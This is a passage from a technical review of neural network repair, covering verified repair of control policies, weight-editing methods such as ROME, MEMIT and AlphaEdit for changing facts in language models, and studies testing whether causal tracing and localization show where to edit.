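Lu and colleagues ran the verifier only before and after the repair. Checking one region took about four minutes on average for the underwater vehicle and 33 minutes for Mountain Car, or roughly 490 processor-hours for all 900 Mountain Car regions. Verifying after every patch would have been far too slow, so they used simulations to guide the search. The final check could have shown that a protected region could no longer be verified, but that didn't happen in either case.

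*Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) compares ISAR with five other methods on the same tasks, including Majd and colleagues' method that changes one layer, another that adjusts all layers, and a safety system that overrides the controller while it runs. Only ISAR repaired failures while keeping every verified region, so restricting the change to one layer was not enough to do both.

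Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry present a method that corrects a controller at one known counterexample while also keeping the system safe on a separate set of states. The method requires a special network architecture, which lets them split the task into two largely independent optimization problems, one for the local correction and one for its wider effects.

### Changing actions instead of weights

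Kresse and colleagues avoid the side effects of weight changes by using a controller that divides the possible states into many small cells and applies one fixed action throughout each cell. Their method, ReachECO, changes the actions only in selected cells. It adds a small circuit that recognizes those cells and corrects the output, leaving the trained weights unchanged.

ReachECO starts from a set of starting states and calculates, step by step, a region that contains every state the system could reach. If this region contains an unsafe state, the method looks for a different action one step earlier. If no action there is safe, it goes back another step and looks for actions that keep the system safe for two steps, and so on.

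Corrections for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one assignment of actions that satisfies all the corrections and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO then repeats the reachability calculation from the earliest step the patch could have affected.

Unlike the general loop for neural networks, this procedure provably ends if its solver always finds an assignment when one exists, because there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps. It returns either a verified controller or "unknown". If it searches every action, it also finds a repair whenever its approximate reachability calculation can verify one.

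The first test was an adaptive cruise control that must not hit a slower car ahead. The starting states covered about 96% of the relevant states from which braking could still prevent a collision. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. Their average reward, the measure of performance used in training, rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The comparison included several other methods, some of which worked on ordinary ReLU networks:

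| Method | Knew which states make a collision unavoidable | Verified | Actions changed | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE, ReLU network | Yes | Not checked | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO | No | Yes | 12.6% | 0.057 |
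| Reinforcement learning, ReLU network | No | No | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same type of controller. Both repairs passed verification, but fine-tuning changed nearly every action. REASSURE, which confines each patch to one linear region, changed the fewest actions, but its network was safer to begin with. The verifier also couldn't handle the patched network. After further reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for safe trajectories, none of the controllers was safe in every simulation.

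Without information about which states make a collision unavoidable, ReachECO had to look at least 11 steps ahead for some corrections. A method that patches only the last decision before a collision would have missed these corrections.

ReachECO's patches don't generalize to unseen failures through shared weights, so the verifier has to find every cell that needs a new action. The repair still covers unseen starting states because the reachability calculation includes all of them.

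A second test, on a simulated docking task, shows that this coverage does not extend beyond the stated starting set. ReachECO verified one of three controllers without changing it, yet that controller failed in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from a wider set of starting points. Before repair, another controller was safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs from the stated set. ReachECO changed that controller's action in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, and then proved that the controller would dock safely from anywhere in that set.

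In the third test, a car had to drive past two obstacles. The original controller was safe in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells and verified the result in 42 seconds. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues point out that the simulations may have missed a rare failure, or the reachability calculation may have raised a false alarm because it overestimates where the car can go. Passing verification after a patch therefore doesn't prove that the original controller would ever have failed.

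All these checks rely on a model of how the system moves, so a proof covers the real vehicle only if the model is accurate. For systems whose dynamics are unknown, *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2025) uses observations from the running system to repair both the controller and its certificate, a function meant to show that the controller is safe. Without a model, a verifier can't calculate every state the system could reach, so the repair again depends on which situations have been observed.

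## Correcting facts in language models by editing a few weights

No verifier can check everything a language model might write, so repairs to these models have to rely on tests. Knowledge editing is a heavily tested kind of repair that changes a few weight matrices so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. The editing method usually receives a single statement, such as "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs". The tests cover paraphrases of the statement and facts that should stay the same. Each edit is a localized patch with one example in its repair set, and the benchmarks contain thousands of edits. Many of the new statements are deliberately false, so the model can't pass by having learned them before the edit.

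The best-known methods, ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), are now used mainly as baselines. They nearly always change the model's answer to the edited statement and its paraphrases. But they also cause the model to give the new answer to other questions about the same subject, and a long series of edits ruins the model. Later methods have made more progress on the second problem than on the first.

### Writing one fact into one matrix

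*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which edits a feed-forward module, a small two-step network inside each layer of a language model. The first step turns the model's internal state at a token into a list of activations, k. The second multiplies k by a matrix W to produce v = Wk, which the model adds to its state. The paper treats k as a key and v as the value it retrieves. For example, the key for "Space Needle" would retrieve a value that later layers use to output "Seattle".

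To choose a layer to edit, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the answer, then restored individual activations to see which ones brought the answer back. Feed-forward modules in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the name. This does not establish that they are the best place to edit.

ROME then computes a key, a new value and a weight change. The key k\* is the average of the activations at the subject's last token across texts with different random openings. ROME uses gradient descent to search for the value v\*, a module output that makes the model give the new answer. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "Microsoft is a" close to what they were, to preserve its general representation of the subject.

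The weight change must make k\* retrieve v\* exactly while disturbing other keys as little as possible. If the columns of K are the keys already in use and those of V are their values, ROME solves

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*,

where Ŵ is the new matrix. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), with C = KKᵀ.

The change has rank one, so it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, and it can alter every entry of W but only in this restricted pattern. Nobody can list all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text.

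For any other key k, the output shifts by (v\* − Wk\*) times the fraction

k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*.

Suppose keys have two entries and the first is much larger in ordinary text, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If k\* is (1, 1), the key (1, 0) receives 1% of the shift and the key (0, 1) receives 99%. Without C, each would receive 50%. The constraint therefore protects keys that resemble common ones by moving the disturbance to rare directions, which less common facts may depend on.

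MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It minimizes

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²,

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and K₀ and V₀ hold those to preserve, usually estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Unlike ROME, it doesn't require the new facts to fit exactly, so it can trade some accuracy on them for less damage elsewhere.

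Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false facts that they built for the purpose. An edit succeeds if the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one. For damage, the benchmark uses similar subjects for which the old answer is still true. If the edit moves the Louvre to Rome, for example, other sights in Paris should stay in Paris. These were the results for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

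| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning damaged the model's knowledge of similar subjects. Limiting the size of the weight changes prevented most of this damage but also most of the generalization. ROME generalized well and did little damage, which suggested that a small, well-placed patch could avoid both kinds of overfitting. However, the tests for damage covered only other subjects, not other facts about the edited subject.

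### One fact through the tests

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) added questions that mention the edited subject or relation but have a different answer. Its running example changes the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. The percentages below are averages over all the edits in its benchmark, applied to the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The first two rows show how often the new answer is more probable than the old one. The other rows show how often the right answer is more probable than the inserted one ("Steve Jobs" in the example).

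| Test | Example | Before | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | Who is the founder of Microsoft? | 13.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | Who established Microsoft? | 15.5% | 99.3% | 95.2% |
| Consequence | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 94.2% | 34.9% | 50.5% |
| Same subject, unrelated fact | When was Microsoft founded? | 80.4% | 6.8% | 17.7% |
| Other subject, same relation | Who is the founder of Amazon? | 84.3% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
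| Other subject, after a reminder of the edit | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | 64.8% | 32.6% | 39.3% |

After ROME makes an edit such as changing Microsoft's founder to Steve Jobs, the model usually assigns "Steve Jobs" a higher probability than the correct date when asked when Microsoft was founded. On questions of this type, ROME raised the average probability of the inserted answer from 0.6% to 54.2%. ROME would still score nearly perfectly on a test limited to the edited fact, a paraphrase of it and the founder of Amazon.

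The way ROME computes its key explains why. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point. The key at "Microsoft" is therefore identical in "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft is headquartered in". The edited matrix retrieves the same new value in both, and only later layers can use the rest of the sentence. Gradient descent optimized that value to make the model answer "Steve Jobs". Amazon has a different key, so the edit barely affects it.

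Methods that don't rely on the subject's key overfit differently. On GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning did better than ROME on unrelated facts about the same subject (51.3% versus 21.8%) but much worse on the same relation for other subjects (40.8% versus 77.2%).

The row for consequences makes the edits look worse than they were. Before the edit, the model was unlikely to name Steve Jobs as a university, so it scored 94.2% without any information about the new founder's education. When Zhang and colleagues instead compared the right answer with the one that was correct before the edit, ROME raised the score from 30.7% to 80.9%. It also raised the average probability of the right answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, so the model did start to use the new fact in its reasoning. But the probability of the inserted answer rose even more, from 0.3% to 41.0%, and often exceeded that of the right answer.

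Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce this overfitting. Editing many facts together made little difference, since each fact still had only one example. Adding paraphrases to the repair set made every result worse except the paraphrase result. Adding other facts about the same subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, improved all four tests of intrusion. As in image classifiers, protecting some correct behavior in the repair set also helped protect similar behavior outside it.

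An unedited model usually handles a new fact sensibly when the prompt states it, so their own remedy, Learn the Inference, sets v\* to make the edited model's internal state and predictions resemble those of the original model with the fact in its prompt. On GPT-J, this raised ROME's score on consequences from 34.9% to 69.8%. The score on facts about the same subject rose from 6.8% to 28.4%, which means the edit still damaged most of them. The score on paraphrases fell by three points.

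### What else has to change

Changing one fact about a person or place often requires changing others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edited model handles these related facts correctly. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then answer that Prince is Carminowe's sibling, name Carminowe's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do, and apply the edit when a question calls Prince "Prince Roger Nelson". It should still answer that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sister and give the same mother as before.

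Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded and only test questions whose underlying facts the model had known before the edit. Even so, the average scores of the weight-editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%. Edits carried over well to other names for the subject, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting. The results for GPT-2 XL were much lower on the other main tests. The table includes MEND, which trains a second network to compute weight changes:

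| Test | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Facts reached through the new answer | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Facts about others that depend on the edit | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Facts about the subject that should stay the same | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

The last row gives a break rate, because the model knew all these facts before the edit. On average, ROME broke about 62% of the tested facts about the same subject. This agrees with the results of Zhang and colleagues, although the two groups used different questions and measures.

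Cohen and colleagues read 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models. The model still gave its old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant, so most failures were new errors caused by the edit.

Arguably, a method given one sentence shouldn't be expected to work out its consequences. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing where the Space Needle is and changing what "the iconic landmark in Seattle" refers to require separate edits. An engineer could list the main consequences and edit those too. Testing with unrealistic edits may also be unfair, since a random new spouse or sibling conflicts with other things the model has learned about that person.

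Cohen and colleagues compared ROME with a method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On average, prompting beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion). The models could therefore work out many consequences of a fact, even a false one, when they read it in the prompt. However, the prompt has to include the fact every time, which editing is meant to avoid.

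ROME's scores also improved with model size, so results on GPT-2 XL probably understate what it can do. However, the edits Huang and colleagues tested on the larger GPT-J still corrupted most of the facts that should have stayed the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that such side effects come mainly from correlations in the model's internal representations. That would fit Baser and colleagues' finding that similar activations predict which facts an edit will disturb.

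### Benchmark scores and written answers

These probability comparisons do not show what an edited model would write. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and edited models to correct the ones they got wrong. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5% when the model had to write an answer, compared with scores of about 96% under the usual protocol for evaluating edits.

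The average understates how well methods such as ROME did, because it includes GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%), which add memory modules instead of rewriting the original weights. The other four methods change existing weights and averaged 52.0%, with ROME at 58.5% and MEMIT at 55.2%. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, did best at 61.1%.

To find out where the usual protocol flatters edits, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and the model Llama-3-8b. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

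| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual protocol | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Put instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Have another language model judge the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Let the answer run until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The usual test uses teacher forcing, which means the model receives each correct word of the answer before it predicts the next one. A model that gets the first word wrong can therefore still get credit for the second. The test also cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct one and gives credit for partial matches. None of this is possible in real use, where nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

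The largest drop comes from the last change. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly answered "April 1st" but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of these answers contain the right fact, so the lower score partly measures whether the model stops after giving it. But a user sees the whole answer, and repeating the inserted words is itself a sign of overfitting, because the edit trained the model to produce those words and nothing after them.

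The exact size of the gap is uncertain. On all 10,467 questions that Llama-3-8b had originally missed, ROME scored 69.1% in the realistic test, compared with 55.6% on the sample of 3,000. That difference is too large to be chance in a random sample of this size, so some other detail of the two tests probably differed. ROME's score also fell less on the older benchmarks. With this model, it fell from 99.6% to 82.0% on the question-answering benchmark ZsRE.

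Generalization was also weaker in written answers. After ROME edits, Llama-2-7b-chat correctly answered 58.5% of the edited questions and 41.1% of their paraphrases, a ratio of 0.70. Most of the near-perfect paraphrase scores in earlier work came from tests that checked only whether the new answer had become more probable than the old one.

### Many edits in a row

Facts keep changing, so a model in use would need one edit after another. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits to each of three models, one at a time. By the end, the models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly in the realistic test, and at most 2.8% of unrelated ones. Those edited with FT-M answered between 22.9% and 53.1% of the edited questions correctly, but at most 20.4% of the unrelated ones. In a smaller experiment, as the researchers used MEMIT to add five batches of 20 facts,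 the model lost the first batch and learned each new batch less well than the one before.

To prevent this kind of decline, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) confines each edit to directions that stored facts don't use. In the two-entry example above, if every stored key had a zero in its second position, AlphaEdit would write the new fact through the second entry alone. The key (1, 0) would then retrieve exactly what it did before.

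To find such directions in a real model, Fang and colleagues break K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with a number (an eigenvalue) for how strongly the stored keys use it. They build a projection matrix P from the directions whose eigenvalue is below 0.01. For any change Δ, the projected change ΔP then satisfies ΔPK₀ ≈ 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀ and the sampled facts keep their values. The equality would be exact if these eigenvalues were zero. The complete update is

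ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the remaining error on the new facts, Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits so that the update disturbs them less, and the identity matrix I limits the size of the change.

Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment with the published code. These are the results for Llama-3 with eight billion parameters:

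| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit, repeated by Suresh and Hariharan | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

Because the test compares two answers, a damaged model that ranks them at random would score about 50%. ROME and MEMIT scored close to that, while AlphaEdit's edits still worked. AlphaEdit's advantage was smaller on GPT-J, where it scored 99.8% on edited statements and MEMIT scored 98.6%, but it again did less damage to facts about similar subjects. On six tests of general language ability, Llama-3 kept its original scores through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. With the other methods, its scores were near zero after 2,000 edits.

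AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sample of Wikipedia facts that it uses to decide which directions are free. The method still lowered the score on similar subjects by more than 21 points, so the keys for those facts must have depended partly on directions that it treats as unused. AlphaEdit also can't write a new fact whose key lies entirely in directions already in use.

Suresh and Hariharan also tried models that Fang and colleagues had not. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% on edited statements and a loss of only four points on similar subjects. It failed on Gemma-2-2B, with 45.3%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this model's extra normalization step breaks the assumption that the change passes on unaltered, because it rescales the edited module's output. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that result is weak evidence against the method because "Paris" and "Berlin" were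 about equally probable in the test before any edit.

By 10,000 edits, Llama-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on a reading test from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also got much worse at telling dangerous requests, which it should refuse, from harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, even though none of the edits had targeted that behavior.

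Their results on the edited statements are harder to interpret. At 5,000 edits, all four models scored between 48% and 49% on these statements. GPT-J then returned to 97.8% at 10,000 edits, and its scores on general language tests had never collapsed. A model damaged by editing is unlikely to recover through more editing, so the measurement at 5,000 may have been faulty. Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits. They traced part of this to a flaw in the published code for generating text, but fixing it did not restore coherence after editing.

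### Long sequences in 2026

Sequential editing appears to fail because of the way separate updates accumulate, rather than because a few matrices have no room for thousands of new facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports experiments with 10,000 facts from CounterFact on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With sequential editing, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 edits. A single change to the same matrices, computed for all the facts together, still worked at 10,000 edits and preserved the model's general ability.

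AlphaEdit failed earlier here than in the other two studies. One possible reason is the number of facts per update, as Fang and colleagues edited 100 facts at a time.

Liu and colleagues derive an update that gives the same result as editing all the facts together, without having to store them. With equal weight on old and new facts, it simplifies to

Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ + (v − Wⱼk)kᵀA⁻¹,

where k and v are the new key and value. The matrix A is the sum of K₀K₀ᵀ and a term kkᵀ for every edit so far, including the new one. Each step corrects only the error that remains on the new fact, and A holds back changes in directions that matter to earlier edits or preserved knowledge. The target v is calculated for the original model, not the edited one.

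They also prove upper limits on how large the weights can become. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows logarithmically for methods that protect them, and stays constant for the new update. These limits describe the worst case. In practice, rounding errors can make the sequential result drift from the joint one.

Editing all the facts in one batch does not solve the problem of written answers. In the realistic test by Yang and colleagues, MEMIT did best this way but still got fewer than 30% of 1,000 edits right.

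Another group of methods handles longer sequences of edits by rescaling gradients. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two such editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit, that remained stable over 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before changing the weights, both subtract a running mean from each gradient used to compute the edit and divide the result by a running standard deviation. When Ma and colleagues removed this step, performance collapsed.

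They also ran the second half of a sequence without the first. Those edits worked less well than they had in the full sequence, so the earlier edits had helped the later ones. They argue that more edits give better estimates of the mean and spread, which keep the updates small and reduce interference between them. An engineer could therefore start with some practice edits, as the paper's method does.

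Stricter tests still show problems much sooner. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured instruction following in models after only a few dozen edits. On Llama-3.1-8B, the overall score of its own method fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report that existing methods often overfit to the edited prompts over long sequences of edits. They also train the model to prefer some of its responses over others, and report better generalization without a loss of general ability.

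*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) argues that some tension is unavoidable because preserving everything requires an ever-growing set of constraints, while relaxing them lets earlier edits or general abilities decay. It proposes penalizing changes to both earlier edits and general abilities without forbidding them.

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) presents LightEdit, which retrieves relevant new facts, adds them to the question and lowers the probability of the model's old answer. The paper reports that LightEdit outperforms existing methods on three benchmarks when there are many edits in sequence. This is consistent with the earlier success of putting a new fact in the prompt, though the system must find the right fact each time.

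### Faults that are not facts

These results don't carry over directly to other faults in language models. ROME and its successors need a subject, because the subject's last token supplies the key. A tendency to end loops one step too early when writing code has no such subject, since the error can appear in any program. Meng and colleagues also note that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. To correct the loop error in the same way, an engineer would first have to find activations that occur whenever the model is about to make it and rarely otherwise.

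## Judging whether the fault was local or distributed

An engineer cannot tell whether a fault was local or distributed just from whether a patch works. Changing twelve weights can make a network read stop signs correctly by compensating for a fault that lies elsewhere. A patch can also fail when the fault is local, because the engineer chose the wrong weights, searched badly or had too few examples.

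### Why a successful patch doesn't locate the fault

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a single unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The network multiplies the result by an outgoing weight of 1, then answers "A" if the score is above 3 and "B" otherwise. Someone damages the network by halving the weight on x₁, so that the unit computes ReLU(0.5x₁ + x₂). An engineer could restore that weight to 1, or leave it alone and double the outgoing weight:

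| Input (x₁, x₂) | Original | Damaged | Damaged weight restored | Outgoing weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4, A | 2, B | 4, A | 4, A |
| (5, 0) | 5, A | 2.5, B | 5, A | 5, A |
| (1, 1.5) | 2.5, B | 2, B | 2.5, B | 4, A |

Each patch changes one weight and corrects both failures. The two patched networks give different outputs on the third input, because doubling the outgoing weight also doubles the contribution of x₂, which was already correct. If x₂ were always zero, the networks would agree on every input, and no test of their outputs could show which weight was damaged.

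An engineer who says "the fault was in these weights" is claiming both that a small patch can remove the failures and that the patched weights caused them. Tests on failures not used in the repair and on inputs the network already handled correctly are enough to test the first claim, but the second also requires evidence about the weights the engineer left alone.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) collected evidence of localization in Alpaca-7B, a language model they wanted to make more truthful. The model has 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. An existing method finds the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to the output of each. This simple edit worked clearly better on those 16 heads than on random sets of 16.

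Wang and Veitch then optimized the edits by training them on pairs of true and false answers. Editing the located heads now worked about as well as editing all the heads, but so did editing many of the random sets. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the edit to all the heads, although none of the five heads was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

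The located heads had looked special mainly because the first kind of edit was weak, which makes the control that changes randomly chosen weights harder to interpret. RepTran easily beat that control, but a better search might have narrowed the gap.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) suggests why edits can work in so many places. It shows that when shifting a module's activations in one direction at some token changes a language model's answer, a rank-one change to the module's weights can produce the same output from the module at that token. So an edit may succeed wherever a module's output can influence the answer, whether or not the model stored the fact there.

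### Why a failed patch doesn't show that the fault was distributed

Sometimes a repair fails because the search missed a solution that exists. Two loop-based methods missed repairs to linear models that Boetius and colleagues found by exact calculation. Similarly, retraining the located weights failed, although Arachne's search found good values for the same weights.

Having too few examples can make a local fault look distributed. After seeing only 11 traffic-sign errors of one type, Arachne corrected none of the unseen errors of that type. This could mean that the fault was distributed, or that 11 photographs were too few to locate a local fault.

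The failures may also have several local causes. If ten unrelated faults each lie in five weights, no patch to five weights will correct all the failures, even though each fault is local. Poor results on a random mixture of failures are therefore especially hard to interpret.

### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds noise and restores activations, to choose the layer that ROME edits. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layers that tracing identifies for a fact are also the best layers for editing it.

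They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J already knew. For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect,

(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised),

where p is the probability of the true answer. An effect of 1 means that restoring the activations around that layer brings back all of the lost probability. They then edited each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time, and measured success by

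(q_after − q_before) / (1 − q_before),

where q is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits would succeed most at the layers with the largest effects.

Tracing results did not predict where edits to GPT-J would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits the model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 had an average success score of 99%.

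Perhaps inserting a false fact is simply a different task from finding a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, some of them closer to what tracing does, and four editing methods. The table shows how much of the variation in edit success a statistical model could explain from the choice of layer alone, and from the layer and the tracing effect together, for two of the methods:

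| What the edit had to do | ROME: layer alone | ROME: layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer alone | Fine-tuning five layers: layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Produce the answer given when the name is noisy | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Erase the true answer | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Strengthen the true answer | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
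| Produce the true answer despite a noisy name | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Tracing helped most in the last task, which most closely resembles the tracing procedure, but even there it added only 3.2 points. Knowing where the model stores a fact didn't help erase it either.

The 94.7% for ROME probably comes mostly from the difference between the last layer and the others, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every other tested layer. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little where the layer left most of the variation unexplained. For success on paraphrases, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation under ROME, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

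Hase and colleagues got nearly the same result when they repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The edited layer explained 92.7% of the variation, and adding tracing raised this to 92.9%. This addresses another possible objection, that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them.

They say this happens because a transformer builds up information about a subject layer by layer, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, because it may correctly show which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, even if it doesn't show which weights to change.

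The best layer to edit also depended on the measure. Editing later layers generally did less damage to the model's description of the subject, while the other scores tended to be better for earlier layers. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two models with at most six billion parameters, so the results might differ for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

### Later tests of causal tracing

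*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located the model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for one prompt, layer 12 for a second wording and layer 20 for a third. An engineer who edited the layer that tracing identified would therefore edit a different layer for each wording.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success varied across layers in almost the same way (correlation 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because editing kept working well beyond the layers where tracing effects were strong. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so their agreement doesn't show that they found the best place to edit.

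*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that take speech as input, edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects.

These positive results don't necessarily contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts. The 2026 comparisons measure which layers do well overall. Tracing could identify a good range of layers for a whole model and still be useless for deciding where to edit one fact.

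The localization method may also matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) found that the results of editing and unlearning (making a model forget something) differed starkly between methods. Tracing looks for components that strongly affect the output. Another approach looks for the layers where the model first retrieves a fact, before later components extract the answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* argues that editing the retrieval step should be more robust, because editing only the later components could leave the knowledge in the model's internal state, where it could still reach the output by another route.

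### Experiments that fix the location in advance

Researchers can avoid guessing where a model stores something by forcing it into weights they choose. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) trained a small random set of weights to memorize a new sentence while freezing the rest, then tested whether five localization methods could find that set. All five had some success.

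They also tested the methods on text that a model had memorized in ordinary training. In one model, switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected by the best method made the model forget 57.7% of the target text on average. But with every method, it was hard to erase one passage without damaging others, so even the successful methods had found neurons that the model used for several passages.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether knowing where a model stores facts helps to remove them. They first trained two language models on facts about invented authors. They then taught each model further facts while changing only a random 10% of its value vectors, the rows of the second matrix in each feed-forward module. They tried to remove the further facts by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%.

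Targeting the correct location gave no detectable advantage. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, none of the 16 differences was statistically significant. Five runs per condition are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the average scores for the balance between forgetting and retaining facts differed by less than 0.01. In another test, on one model, the researchers trained the feed-forward modules to match those of a model that had never learned the facts. Changing the wrong 10% reproduced the outputs about as well as changing the right 10%.

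The result doesn't directly apply to a patch of twelve weights, because training has a lot of freedom when it can change 10% of the value vectors. But it shows that a fault with a known location can still be corrected by changing weights elsewhere.

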